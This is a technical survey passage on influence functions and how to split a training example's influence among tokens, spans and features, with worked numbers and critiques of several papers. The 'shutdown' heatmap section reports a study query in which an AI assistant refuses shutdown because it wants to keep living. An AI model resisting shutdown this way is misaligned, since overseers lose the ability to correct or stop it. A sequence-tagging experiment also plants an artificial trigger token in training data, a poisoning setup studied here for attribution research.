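IF+ ranks "2/10", the rating from the negative review, first. Masking "8/10" raises the model's error on the positive review from 0.05 to 0.27. The masked review therefore has a larger loss gradient and pushes the model harder towards the positive class, so its influence is 0.032, compared with 0.011 for the full review. Masking "2/10" likewise strengthens the negative review's push towards the negative class, changing its influence from −0.014 to −0.060. IF+ subtracts the masked score from the original, so the useful rating, "8/10", gets a negative score and the opposing one, "2/10", gets a positive score.

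Masking both texts corrects the signs, because removing the evidence raises the error for both, and the product then depends on whether the labels agree. This may explain the gap between 8.6% and 78.0%, though Zhang and colleagues did not test it.

The example also gives a reason to be cautious about the high score. Only 0.006 of the 0.090 comes from the rating that the two reviews share. The rest comes from the intercept and would appear for any two positive reviews whose masked words had made them easy to classify. A method can therefore score well on label agreement without matching the content of the spans.

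Label agreement derives from the identical class test in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020), which requires the most relevant training example to have the class the model predicted for the test example. The paper presents this test as only a minimal requirement. The misleading scores that Koh and Liang got for handwritten digits without the Hessian would have passed it perfectly.

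The semantic measure has a different weakness, in that it favours the methods that most resemble it. Zhang and colleagues represent a span by the model's final embedding of the full text minus its embedding of the masked text, and compare spans by the cosine between these differences. IF++ and TracIn++ also choose their pairs by comparing full and masked texts, and their gradients come from the last layers of the same model. The researchers say that the measure matches human judgement, but they present no human ratings.

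They also tried retraining after removing the highest-ranked examples, pooled over all the test cases. On MAMS, removing the top 20% as ranked by IF+ lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the top 50% lowered it by 1.5. They call these results inconclusive and attribute them to randomness in training. Since they removed whole examples, even a clear result would not have shown that the spans were right.

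Zhang and colleagues tested faithfulness by comparing each ranking with the one that TracIn++ produces on the unmodified final model. The average rank correlation was 0.60 for TracIn++ and 0.59 for IF++, compared with 0.55 for a version that used the last three checkpoints. IF++ varied much more between runs. They acknowledge that agreement with this reference doesn't make an explanation correct. A correlation of 0.60 is also low for copies that differ from the reference model by a single training step, which suggests that the rankings are fragile.

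### Tracing the importance of a test word

Meng and colleagues link the two texts without masking the test example. Their method has three steps:

1. Differentiate the probability of the chosen label with respect to the embedding of each test word, and add up the coordinates of each gradient. The word with the highest sum is the salient word, and a(θ) is its sum.
2. Estimate how a would change if a training example z had slightly more weight. By the chain rule, this is −∇a(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z), which is the influence formula with a in place of the test loss. Here a positive value means that z makes the test word more salient.
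3. In the most influential training examples, replace one word at a time with an unknown-word token, and record how much the influence changes.

One example of the method uses short film reviews. A model misclassified a review that called lowering one's expectations "the best way" to enjoy the film, because it relied on the word "best". The training examples most responsible included "another best of the year selection", where "best" is praise. The model seems to have erred because it didn't separate the two uses of the word.

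Many of the retrieved training examples contain the salient test word or a close variant, so an ordinary text search would find some of them. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes such a search for language models, which finds the longest spans of a model's output that appear word for word in the training data and returns documents containing them. The search covers trillions of tokens and needs no gradients. A match proves that the text was in the training data, but not that it affected the output. An exact-match search would also miss a link between "8/10" and "7/10", which an influence score can reveal.

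Meng and colleagues also tested the method by changing words in the training data and retraining. When they substituted words in one training example for each test example, accuracy on IMDB film reviews fell from 93.2% to 68.1%. These edits could have changed much of the training set, since IMDB has 25,000 training reviews and 25,000 test reviews. Meng and colleagues report no control with random substitutions, so it's unclear how much of this large drop came from choosing the right words and how much from damaging the data.

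#### Using integrated gradients for the test word

Meng and colleagues chose the raw gradient because influence functions need an importance score that one can differentiate with respect to the parameters. They rejected several other attribution methods for lacking this property. Integrated gradients has it for any smooth network, because each of its terms is a gradient that depends smoothly on θ. For a test word t with embedding xₜ and baseline x′ₜ, the score is

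aₜ(θ) = (xₜ − x′ₜ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ₓₜF(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), θ)

where F is the probability of the label and ∇ₓₜ is the gradient with respect to the embedding of t. Holding the embeddings fixed and differentiating with respect to θ gives

∇aₜ(θ) = (1/m) Σₖ ∇[(xₜ − x′ₜ) · ∇ₓₜF(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), θ)]

Each term takes one double backward pass. This adds m passes for each test word but no work for each training example, because the same vector H⁻¹∇aₜ can be reused for the whole training set.

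Replacing raw gradients with integrated gradients lets us measure what share of a training example's effect on the prediction, relative to the baseline, goes through each test word. Completeness holds for every value of θ, so it still holds after differentiating with respect to θ. A training example's influences on the test words' scores therefore add up to its influence on F(x, θ) − F(x′, θ), whereas raw gradients give no such total.

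Integrated gradients also have an advantage over the raw gradient when the model is already confident. In the small classifier, the test review contains only "8/10", which has a weight of 2. Suppose a training review raises that weight by 0.01, making the model rely on the rating slightly more. The raw gradient for the rating falls from 0.2100 to 0.2094 because the probability curve is flatter at the new point, while the integrated gradients score, with a baseline of zero, rises from 0.3808 to 0.3818. Measuring influence on the raw gradient would therefore wrongly show that the review made the rating less important.

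### Masking compared with gradients

Whether masking or integrated gradients is faster depends on the number of spans to test. A text of N tokens contains N(N + 1)/2 spans, or 20,100 for a review of 200 tokens. *Sent2Span* (2021), which uses masking to find descriptions of clinical trials in medical papers, limits spans to M tokens, which leaves M(2N − M + 1)/2. With a limit of ten, the review has 1,955. Each masked span requires its own parameter gradient, while integrated gradients with 100 points takes at most about as long as computing 500 parameter gradients. Masking is much faster than integrated gradients if a parser has already divided the review into, say, a dozen clauses, as Zhang and colleagues suggest for texts without marked spans.

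One can score masked copies of a training text without computing their parameter gradients. An influence score is the rate at which the loss on the training text changes as the parameters move along the vector H⁻¹∇L(test). One can estimate this rate for each masked copy by moving the parameters a small distance forwards and backwards along that vector and comparing the two losses, which takes two forward passes per copy. The distance has to be small enough for the loss to change almost linearly, but large enough for the difference in loss to exceed rounding error.

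With a full influence function, computing H⁻¹∇L(test) may take longer than the masking or gradient steps. Zhang and colleagues needed about 20 minutes per test example on one GPU, even though their gradients covered only 12 million parameters. Masking and gradients both need this vector, so for a handful of training examples, choosing one over the other makes little difference to the total time.

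#### Words that work together

Masking a span measures the joint effect of its words, which can differ from the sum of their separate effects. In the worked example without an intercept, the scores for removing "great" and removing the rating separately add up to −0.0029, but removing both together gives +0.0057, the whole influence of the review. In real text, masking "not" in "not good" leaves a phrase with the opposite meaning, so masking the whole phrase is more informative than masking its words one at a time.

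Repetition can make masking understate a span's importance. If a review contains both "8/10" and "four stars out of five", the model may classify it just as easily if only one is masked. Masking them separately could then suggest that neither matters. Detecting this requires masking pairs of spans, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of spans.

Integrated gradients scores every word in one calculation, and adding the scores of the words in a phrase gives a score for the phrase. But this sum is only certain to equal the effect of masking the phrase when the phrase is the entire text and the mask is the same as the baseline.

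#### Unnatural inputs

A review with twelve masks in a row is also unlike almost anything the classifier has seen, so part of the change in influence may be caused by the masks themselves. *SpanBERT* (2019) notes that BERT's pre-training masks individual tokens. RoBERTa's does too, and fine-tuning a classifier on reviews normally uses no masks. SpanBERT masks runs of words during pre-training, but they average only 3.8 words and never exceed ten.

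Masking a longer span removes more content and makes the input more unusual, so scores for long and short spans are hard to compare. Comparing each span with random spans of the same length in the same text would help. Another option, used in some work on input attribution, is to replace the span with plausible words and average over several choices. This requires one gradient for each choice.

Integrated gradients also evaluates the model on unnatural inputs, since embeddings partway between a word and the baseline don't correspond to any actual text. A masked review is at least a sequence of real tokens. Gradient times input uses only the original review, but it uses the effect of a tiny change in a word's embedding to predict the effect of removing the word.

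Gradients and masking can also be combined. Bacha and George used gradients to make influence maps of training images because perturbing regions one at a time takes more computation. They checked the maps by hiding pixels and comparing the effect with that of hiding random ones. On text, one could use gradients to narrow a long document to a few candidate spans and then mask those.

### Attributing influence to labels

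Some tasks have a label for every token, such as named entity recognition, where a model marks which words name people, places or organisations. *Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models* (Jain, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) estimates segment influence, which is how much the labels on part of a training text affected the labels the model predicts for part of a test text. Segment influence removes labels and keeps the words, which is the reverse of masking.

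For a segment a, they define the conditional loss CL(a), which is the negative log probability of the labels in a given the text and all the other labels. Taking the labels away amounts to subtracting this loss from the training objective. The influence of a on a test segment b is then, with the sign used here,

∇CL(b)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇CL(a)

To check the formula, Jain and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 news texts. They removed the labels of 400 training tokens one at a time, retraining after each removal, and measured the change in loss on 20 test tokens that the model had got wrong. The predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.89. This is much more direct evidence than label agreement, because the researchers removed exactly what they were scoring. But the test used a linear model. For their neural networks, they used only the final layer, left out the Hessian and scored single tokens.

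One experiment with a neural model used training data with an artificial token inserted so that the model learned to label whatever followed it as a person. For test examples containing this token, the training token that segment influence ranked highest was always next to a copy of the inserted token. Whole-example influence ranked a training example containing the inserted token first only 26.3% of the time.

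Another experiment used a real labelling inconsistency in a dataset of medical abstracts. Paid online workers labelled the training set and sometimes included the dosage when marking a treatment, but the medical experts who labelled the test set did not. For each test dosage that the model got wrong, Jain and colleagues checked whether the most helpful and most harmful training examples had conflicting dosage labels. They did in 97.9% of cases with segment influence and 35.4% with whole-example influence. Comparing the model's token representations reached 87.5%, but only when the researchers searched separately for similar tokens with the same label and with a different one. Someone would have no reason to search that way unless they already suspected a labelling conflict.

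Storage limits the method. For a standard news dataset and a BERT-base model, storing the gradients for every possible segment would take about 240 gigabytes, even for the final layer alone. Restricting segments to single tokens reduces this to 9 gigabytes.

Segment influence can't show which words matter in a film review with a single sentiment label, because there is only one label to remove. It also doesn't show which input words made a training label influential. In the experiment with the inserted token, it identified the labelled word next to the artifact, and a person still had to notice the artifact.

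The distinction between words and labels is less clear in a language model, because each token is both a label the model learns to predict and part of the input for predicting later tokens. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) scores tokens as labels. It updates the model for the text being explained and measures the absolute difference in each training token's log-likelihood between the updated versions. This needs no masks, but the absolute value does not show whether a token supported or opposed the output. Scoring only a token's own likelihood would also miss any influence it had by making later tokens easier to predict.

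## Dividing influence over the tokens of a language model's training text

A language model learns to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it, so the loss on a training text z with tokens x₁, …, x_T is a sum over positions:

L(z, θ) = Σₜ ℓₜ(θ), with ℓₜ(θ) = −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, θ)

Each token is the target of one term in this sum and part of the input to all later terms. In a text of 512 tokens, the first token is an input to 511 predictions and the last is an input to none.

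A token's influence is ambiguous because the model learns to predict the token and also uses it as context for predicting others. Training could skip predicting the token but keep it as context, or blank it out of the context but still teach the model to predict it. Deleting the token does both, and also makes the next token follow a different word. Koh and Liang's formula for edited examples covers deletion, but it needs a new parameter gradient for every edit. Most token-level scores for language models start from the unedited text, and they differ in which of the token's roles they measure.

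### Three scores for the same text

Grosse and colleagues call the test example a query. It consists of a prompt and a completion, and the loss covers only the completion. As before, let s = H⁻¹∇L(test), so that the influence of a training text is s · ∇L(z). They approximate H with EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds most of that layer's curvature matrix from two much smaller matrices.

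The main score is a position score. A layer applies the same weights at every position, so the gradient for those weights is a sum with one term, rₜ, for each position t. The score for position t is s · rₜ, and the scores add up to the estimated influence of the whole text.

However, the term rₜ also depends on tokens other than the one at position t. It multiplies the activations that enter the layer at that position by the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output there. The activations contain information from earlier tokens, and the gradient contains information from later predictions. If a model stored the content of a clause at its comma, the comma could have a high score even though changing it would make little difference. The heatmap can also be off by one token, because the model predicts each token from the position before it. If "President George Washington" is influential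 because the model learns to predict "George", the heatmap marks "President".

Grosse and colleagues also define two scores that separate the token's roles. The output-token score treats the token as a target. Multiply its loss ℓₜ by 1 + ε and leave the rest of the training text alone. The influence then changes at the rate

output score = s · ∇ℓₜ ≈ [ℓₜ(θ) − ℓₜ(θ − αs)] / α

for a small α. Moving the parameters by −αs lowers the loss on the query, and the score measures how much the same step lowers the loss on each training token. Two forward passes, one with each set of parameters, therefore score all the tokens in the text. These scores also add up to the influence of the text, because the losses add up to L(z).

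The input-token score treats the token as context. Multiply its embedding eₜ by 1 + ε and keep all the targets, including the token itself as a target:

input score = eₜ · ∂[s · ∇L(z)]/∂eₜ ≈ [eₜ · ∂L(z, θ)/∂eₜ − eₜ · ∂L(z, θ − αs)/∂eₜ] / α

This approximation is gradient times input applied to the influence score. It needs one ordinary backward pass with each set of parameters, and each pass covers every token. Repeating the pair of passes at m points between a zero baseline and the real text would give the integrated gradients of influence. Grosse and colleagues use only the real text and acknowledge that they found no satisfying way to define removing an input token.

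The three scores can differ widely for a text with a single prediction. Suppose a training text and a query both contain "water … of hydrogen", and only the prediction of "hydrogen" counts. Let the log-odds of "hydrogen" be 2x₁ + 0.5x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of "water" and "of" in the context, both equal to 1. If H is the identity matrix, the influence is 0.0115. The position score assigns all of it to "of", where the model makes the prediction, and the output-token score assigns all of it to "hydrogen". The input-token score is −0.0155 for "water" and +0.0004 for "of". The score for "water" is negative because "water" makes the training text easier to fit, as "8/10" does in the film-review example.

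### The "water" and "shutdown" heatmaps

Grosse and colleagues compared the three scores on two queries to a model with 52 billion parameters. The first query has the prompt "Water is composed of" and the completion "hydrogen and oxygen". Its most influential training text is about hydrogen cars and contains the same sentence. The input-token score is highest for "water", and the output-token score is highest for "hydrogen". The position score highlights "of", the position from which the model predicts "hydrogen", so the three heatmaps agree more than they appear to.

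In the "shutdown" query, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down because it wants to keep living. The influential text is a story about a man dying of thirst who meets a snake. The position score highlights words such as "he" and "well", while the output-token score highlights "monster" and "anything to drink". Shifting the position heatmap forward by one token wouldn't produce the output-token heatmap, because "he" never comes directly before "monster" or "anything to drink" in the story.

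The researchers conclude that the input and output scores can help identify the tokens that matter, and that the position score is useful for finding important sentences or paragraphs. The evidence for the first conclusion is thin, because the researchers used only two texts and judged which tokens were relevant by reading them. The "water" text repeats the query almost word for word, so the relevant tokens are obvious. It is much less obvious which words in a desert story should affect an assistant's reply about being shut down, and "monster" may simply look more plausible to a reader than "he".

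The signs of the scores are also hard to use. Grosse and colleagues report learning very little from whether an individual token's influence was positive or negative. The negative score of "water" in the calculation above suggests one reason for this in the case of input tokens.

The researchers also noticed that texts often seemed unrelated to the query when almost all of their influence fell on a few tokens. They therefore marked a text as spurious if the Euclidean length of its list of token scores was more than two thirds of the sum of the scores' absolute values. If k tokens share all the influence equally, this ratio is 1/√k, so the rule excludes a text whose influence falls on one or two tokens but keeps one whose influence is shared equally by three. The researchers left open whether these texts reflect an error in the calculation or a real pattern of influence.

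### Splitting influence through the embedding table

Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, take a different route to word scores. They apply TracIn to the table of word embeddings and ignore the model's other parameters. A text only produces a gradient for the rows of the table that belong to its own words. The dot product of two such gradients therefore reduces to a sum over the words that both texts contain. With the sign used here, and for a single checkpoint,

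TracIn-WE(z, test) = Σ_w ∇_w L(z) · ∇_w L(test)

where ∇_w is the gradient with respect to the row for word w. Each term is the score of one word, so the word scores add up to the total without any integration.

One example is a training comment labelled non-toxic that contains both "too lazy" and "end it". Its influence on a toxic comment that insults someone as lazy is −9.2, of which "lazy" accounts for −7.6. Its influence on another toxic comment, whose harmful phrase contains "end", is −3.45, of which "end" accounts for −3.12. The second toxic comment also mentions "lazy days of summer", but "lazy" accounts for only −0.25 of the influence on that comment.

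The score only compares identical words, but it still depends on context because the gradient for a word passes through all the layers above the embedding table, and so depends on how the model uses the word in that sentence. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with invented sentence pairs for a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The contribution of "not" was 0.34 between two pairs that used it as an ordinary negation and had the same label. It was −0.12 when the labels differed, and −0.05 when one of the pairs used "not only". Texts without a common word can still influence each other through the special tokens that mark the start and end of every input, but then none of the influence is attributed to ordinary words.

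"First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence" uses the first layer because of what it calls a cancellation effect in later ones. Many examples push the last layer's weights in opposing directions, which produces large influence scores but little net change in the weights. To test the choice, the paper removes the 10 to 100 most helpful training examples for each of 40 comments, retrains a small BERT classifier ten times for each number removed, and averages the results. Removing the examples selected by TracIn on the embeddings lowered the prediction for the correct class by 0.100, compared with 0.013 for TracIn on the last layer and 0.008 for influence functions on the last layer. A score based on shared words weighted by their rarity, without embedding gradients, lowered it by 0.067, so much of the improvement comes from matching distinctive words. The experiment removed whole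 examples, so it does not test whether the method divides influence correctly among words.

There are several reasons to be cautious about using this method on language models. Yeh and colleagues tested classifiers and note that their finding about the last layer may not hold for models that generate text. Grosse and colleagues found that influence in language models is spread evenly over the layers on average, with the middle layers capturing the more abstract patterns, so a score from the embedding table alone would probably miss some of those patterns. Some language models, including GPT-2, also use the embedding table to turn their final activations back into words. In these models, every prediction produces a gradient for every row of the table, so the sum is no longer limited to the words the texts share.

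### Tokens with large gradients

The output-token score s · ∇ℓₜ grows with the norm of the token's gradient, which is usually large when the model predicts the token badly. In *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*, Liu and Yang (2024) argue that influence functions overrate tokens with large gradients. For models trained in small batches, they derive upper limits on the error of an influence estimate and show that these limits rise with the gradient norm. A high limit allows a large error but doesn't prove that there is one, so their experiments are stronger evidence. They retrained a classifier of handwritten digits without each of 100 training images in turn and found that the error in the predicted parameters grew roughly in line with the gradient norm.

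Another experiment used a Qwen language model with about half a billion parameters. Ten tokens were sampled from each of ten training texts, and the model was retrained without one token at a time. Most of the parameter changes were smaller than 10⁻⁴, and removing some tokens with large gradients caused little or no change. This is direct evidence about individual tokens, but it covers only 100 of them. It also measures how far the parameters moved, and a small movement could still matter to a particular query.

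Their correction, called HAIF, is to give every token's gradient the same length before adding them up:

HAIF(z, test) = ∇L(test) · A(Σₜ A(∇ℓₜ)), with A(v) = v/‖v‖

The inner A acts on each token and the outer A on the whole text. There is no Hessian. To test it, Liu and Yang trained models on short biographies of invented people and asked for details such as a date of birth. When a model answered correctly, the score should have ranked that person's biography first. The results for a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters were as follows:

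| Score | Curvature | Normalisation | Correct biography ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | no | none | 5.6% |
| EK-FAC | yes | none | 9.3% |
| Cosine of the gradients | no | whole text | 12.2% |
| RelatIF | yes | whole text | 21.9% |
| HAIF, inner A only | no | tokens | 94.1% |
| HAIF | no | tokens and whole text | 95.6% |

Normalising the tokens accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Dividing by the length of the whole gradient, as the cosine does, leaves its direction unchanged, and a few large token gradients have already determined that direction. Liu and Yang also tested a model on passages from its own training texts, where the large gradients were mostly in the opening tokens. Several influence scores found the source about as well as HAIF when the passage included the opening, but all except HAIF became less accurate when it began further into the text.

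A single badly predicted token with a very large gradient can dominate both a text's total influence and its heatmap. This may explain some of the texts that Grosse and colleagues marked as spurious, but nobody has tested whether such tokens dominate those texts.

The evidence supports HAIF better as a way to find a source than as a measure of influence. For the biographies, retraining without each candidate showed that the expected text was the most influential for every correct answer. A harder dataset replaced dates with clues, so the model had to infer "01/01" from a birth "on New Year". On that dataset, retraining showed the expected biography to be the most influential for only 13.3% of the correct answers, while HAIF picked it for 42.1% with a Qwen model of about the same size. HAIF often picked the text that a person would call the source even though removing a different text had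 a larger effect.

Giving every token's gradient the same length also discards information. A token that the model has already learned perfectly has almost no gradient and can hardly change the parameters, yet HAIF gives it as much weight as a token the model is still learning. The normalised scores also no longer add up to an estimated change in loss. Liu and Yang used them to rank whole texts, not to highlight tokens.

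### Influence as a covariance of losses

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse Hessian by looking at many slightly different models. They sample parameters w near the trained parameters θ, with probability proportional to

exp(−Σᵢ L(zᵢ, w) − (γ/2)‖w − θ‖²)

The first term favours models that fit the training data, and the second keeps them close to the original, with γ setting how close. If extra weight goes to one term of the training loss, the average loss on a query changes at a rate equal to minus the covariance of the two losses. With the sign used here, the influence of training token t on query token u is therefore

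Cov(ℓₜ(w), ℓᵤ(w))

A positive value means that the two losses tend to rise and fall together across the sampled models, so giving the training token more weight would also lower the loss on the query token.

The calculation samples models by taking small training steps from θ, with a pull back towards θ and random noise at each step. A forward pass through each sampled model computes the loss on each training and query token. One set of samples is enough to compute the covariance for every pair of tokens.

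Like the output-token score, this score treats a training token as a target and keeps its role as context fixed. Kreer and colleagues show that when the Hessian is invertible, the leading term of the covariance is the ordinary influence function, so the two scores estimate nearly the same quantity in different ways. The covariance also includes higher-order effects that a single gradient does not capture.

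A covariance can be large just because one token's loss varies a lot, which is another form of the gradient-norm problem. The researchers therefore divide each covariance by the standard deviations of the two losses, so their heatmaps show correlations between −1 and 1. To leading order, this divides a training token's score by the square root of its influence on itself, as RelatIF can do for whole examples.

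On Pythia-2.8B, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, the most strongly correlated tokens included translations ("She" and "elle"), numbers and their spellings ("3" and "three"), and related words ("objectives" and "goals"). These examples show that the score can detect links in meaning, but the researchers did not retrain the model to test whether training on "elle" changed its prediction of "She".

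Kreer and colleagues used whole examples in their retraining tests. On small images, they retrained a classifier on many random subsets of the data and measured how well each method predicted the resulting losses. The Bayesian score matched EK-FAC to within the margin of error on the larger datasets and did slightly better on the smaller ones. The only language model they tested this way was Pythia-14M, which is about 200 times smaller than the model that produced the word pairs. There the Bayesian score did worse than EK-FAC. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling models properly, which depends on settings such as the step size and γ. There is no established way to choose these settings for language models.

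The relative speed of EK-FAC and the Bayesian method depends on the size of the model and the number of queries. EK-FAC was about five times faster on the image classifier, which had about two million parameters. The Bayesian method was about 100 times faster on the largest Pythia models, with 400 training sequences and 18 queries. EK-FAC requires a large initial computation, so its average time per query would fall with more queries.

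Grosse and colleagues score every token in a training text with two forward passes. Kreer and colleagues therefore overstate the difficulty for training tokens when they say that classical methods need a separate pass for every token and are impractical at this level of detail. Their claim is more accurate for query tokens, because each one needs its own vector s. The Bayesian method therefore has the clearest advantage when someone wants the influence of every training token on every query token.

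### Updating the model in both directions

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* updates two copies of the model separately, one with ten steps that lower the loss on the generated text and the other with ten steps that raise it. Each step divides the gradient by an estimate of the curvature in each parameter. A training token's score is the absolute difference in its log-likelihood between the two updated models.

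If the steps are small, the two models lie at about θ − αs and θ + αs, and the score is roughly 2α|s · ∇ℓₜ|. This is the absolute value of the output-token score, with a cruder estimate of the curvature, so tokens with large gradients should tend to score highest here too.

The method was tested on two models with the GPT-2 architecture, one trained on Wikipedia abstracts and the other on books. After a prompt about ancient Rome, the first model wrote a sentence containing "centered on the city of Rome". The top-ranked training text contained the same phrase, and the tokens in that phrase had the largest scores. A text search would also find this match. For an imitation of a battlefield memoir, the highlighted tokens included several uses of "I" and words such as "flag" and "bullets", which suggests that the scores can also reflect style.

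To test the rankings of whole texts, the researchers took one training step on the ten highest-ranked Wikipedia texts and measured how much the probability of the generated text changed. The average change was 77.7%, compared with 57.0% for texts from a keyword search and 8.8% for random texts. With only the top text, the keyword search did better, at 159.1% against 133.8%. For four generated passages in the style of the books, they also removed the highest-ranked texts and retrained from scratch. The loss on the passages rose more than when they removed texts chosen by three other methods. They did not run either test on tokens, and they state that they have not established that the highlighted tokens play a causal role.

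### Features in place of tokens

All the scores above divide influence directly among tokens or positions. *Correcting Influence* (Yu, Ghosal and Gan, 2026) argues that this wrongly assumes the tokens in a text are independent. Because the words of a sentence depend on one another, it argues, a token's score also includes the effects of the words around it.

Yu and colleagues' objection about token independence is right about how people read a heatmap, but it goes too far as a criticism of the mathematics. A language model's loss is a sum over tokens even when they depend strongly on one another, because each term is already conditional on the earlier tokens. The gradient is therefore also a sum. The influence formula doesn't need independent tokens either, since its derivation uses only the minimum of the loss and the Hessian. Yu and colleagues criticise the output-token score, which has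 a clear meaning as the effect of giving one prediction more weight. Independence becomes a problem when someone interprets this score as the effect of deleting the word. The objection fits the position score better, and Grosse and colleagues had already warned that the position score mixes information from the whole text.

Yu and colleagues instead propose dividing influence among features. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network attached to a layer of the language model. The autoencoder rewrites the layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero for any given text. Each entry in the list is a feature, and researchers often find that a feature responds to a recognisable concept. The method calculates a training text's influence only for the parameters after the autoencoder, then divides it among the text's features.

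The starting point is integrated gradients, with a baseline in which every feature is zero. To save time, the method evaluates the gradient only at the real features, which reduces it to gradient times input with features in place of embeddings. Apart from the sign convention, the score for feature j is

rⱼ × ∂[s · ∇L(r)]/∂rⱼ

As with embeddings, one backward pass gives the scores for all the features, and Yu and colleagues report that this is 10 to 20 times faster in practice than handling the features one at a time. But the scores no longer satisfy completeness, and their signs can be misleading, as found earlier for "8/10". The method colours the words by carrying each feature's score back to the tokens that activate it.

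The experiments tested this on two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters that answer multiple-choice questions. The features overlapped much less than the word embeddings did. In one of the models, 98.7% of feature pairs were nearly uncorrelated, compared with 64.9% for the embeddings. However, uncorrelated features can still depend on each other, and lists that are mostly zeros tend to overlap little, whatever they represent. A penalty meant to make the features more orthogonal reduced accuracy and sparsity, so the final heatmaps don't use it.

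For a test question about why Orion seems to change position in the sky, the most influential training example was a question about when the Earth's rotation makes stars appear to move. The heatmap for one of that example's main features highlighted "Earth rotating on its axis" and "across the sky". The heatmap groups words from different parts of the sentence into one idea, which separate token scores do not do.

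In a larger test, the researchers ranked the features by their average influence over the retrieved training examples, then switched off the top 25 to 200 while the model answered the test question. This changed the answers more than switching off the most active features, the most frequent ones or a random selection. Keeping only the top-ranked features also preserved more of the answers. The ranking therefore finds features the model uses on the test question. But the researchers didn't change the training data, so the test can't show that the highlighted training words taught the model to use those features. They also didn't compare the ranking with ordinary feature attribution on the test question, which might have found the same features without calculating influence.

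Other parts of the procedure limit what it can find. It leaves out everything the layers before the autoencoder learned from the training text. Inserting the autoencoder also lowered accuracy on one set of questions by 2.4 points for one model and 0.8 for the other. To save time, the method first narrows the training set to the 1% to 10% of examples with the highest gradient dot products, so any influential example outside that group can't appear in the heatmaps. Grosse and colleagues found that, in a language model with 810 million parameters, the texts with the highest dot products had no noticeable connection to the query.

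### What each definition holds fixed

| Score | Role of the training token | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position score | mixed | the share of the weight update from one position | the whole text, as both context and targets |
| Output-token score | target | the weight on predicting the token | the token as context for later predictions |
| Input-token score | context | the size of the token's embedding | every target, including the token itself |
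| TracIn on word embeddings | mainly context | the table row for a word that both texts contain | all parameters above the embedding table |
| HAIF | target | the direction of the token's gradient | the length of the gradient, set to 1 for every token |
| Bayesian influence | target | the weight on predicting the token, averaged over nearby models | the token as context for later predictions |
| Bidirectional updates | target | the parameters, moved towards and away from the query | the whole training text |
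| Sparse-autoencoder features | context, through features | the strength of one feature | the training label and all parameters before the autoencoder |

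## From token scores to patterns in a dataset

A heatmap covers one training example, but an artifact is a correlation across many. "8/10" may have the highest token score in one influential film review because of something peculiar to that review, but if ratings score highest in hundreds of influential reviews, the classifier probably relies on them in general. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tried three ways of drawing such conclusions from influential examples, and proposed checking each conclusion by editing texts. They used BERT classifiers and computed influence over the last layer only, so their results are evidence about small text classifiers from around 2021, not about current language models.

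### Pooling the evidence

Some artifacts are granular, meaning they consist of particular tokens, such as a rating. Others are abstract patterns, such as two sentences sharing most of their words. Software can count tokens, but a person usually has to recognise an abstract pattern.

To find abstract patterns, Pezeshkpour and colleagues use heatmaps. For each test example, they show the most helpful and most harmful training examples with the high-scoring tokens highlighted, and the reader looks for something the examples have in common.

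To find granular artifacts, they take the top and bottom k% of the influence ranking, record the highest-scoring token in each of these training examples, and sort the tokens by how often each was recorded. On film reviews they used the top and bottom 10% of 5,000 training reviews, so the count for each test review covered 1,000 training reviews. A raw count favours words that are common everywhere. Suppose "movie" is the top token in 60 of the 1,000 influential reviews and in 60 of 1,000 random ones, while "8" is the top token in 40 of the influential reviews and 5 of the random ones. The count ranks "movie" first, although only "8" is the top token more often in influential reviews than in random ones. Dividing each token's count by its count in the random reviews would correct this.

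The third approach trains a second, much simpler classifier for each test example. It represents each training text as a bag of words, which records the words in the text but not their order, and uses logistic regression to separate the most influential texts from the least influential. The words with the largest weights are the candidates. This approach doesn't use token scores, so it finds words that tend to accompany high influence, whether or not the influence depends on them. It can miss a word that is equally common in the most and least influential texts, which counting would pick up.

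Counting takes a lot of computation if the token scores come from the derivative of influence, because each pair of training and test reviews needs its own scores. With 100 test reviews, there are 100,000 pairs. Scores for the classifier's ordinary output depend only on the training review, so 5,000 sets are enough. However, those scores don't show which words link a training review to the test prediction.

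### The four-step procedure

The full procedure goes from a set of test texts to a verified artifact:

1. Choose a validation set, either an ordinary sample or a small set of deliberately difficult examples.
2. For each validation example, score the tokens of the text itself, retrieve the influential training examples, and score the tokens inside those.
3. To find granular artifacts, pool the top tokens over the whole validation set and look for any that appear unexpectedly often. To find abstract ones, read the heatmaps.
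4. Edit the validation texts to remove or change the suspected artifact, and measure how often the model's predictions change.

The last step is needed because, according to Han and colleagues, finding a pattern in influential examples is a necessary but not sufficient condition for concluding that the model exploited it. Editing the validation texts tests whether the model uses the pattern. Testing whether the highlighted training examples taught the model to use it would require changing the training data and retraining.

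### Ratings in film reviews

The first experiment used the IMDB classifier described at the start, whose 100 test reviews all contained a rating. A method scored a hit on a test review if a number from 1 to 10 was among its top five tokens. The table also includes results for a second artifact, word overlap, measured as the percentage of cases in which the top training token appeared in both sentences of a pair. "Nearest neighbours" ranks training examples by how close their internal representations in the model are to the test example's.

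| Training examples ranked by | Tokens scored by | Ratings (%) | Word overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| not used (test text only) | plain gradients | 64 | – |
| not used (test text only) | integrated gradients | 78 | – |
| RelatIF | equal scores for all tokens | 0 | 32.0 |
| RelatIF | plain gradients | 98 | 37.9 |
| RelatIF | integrated gradients | 78 | 39.5 |
| RelatIF | bag-of-words classifier | 48 | – |
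| nearest neighbours | plain gradients | 84 | 71.6 |
| nearest neighbours | integrated gradients | 53 | 80.9 |
| nearest neighbours | bag-of-words classifier | 99 | – |
| random choice | random choice | 1.7 | 16.7 |

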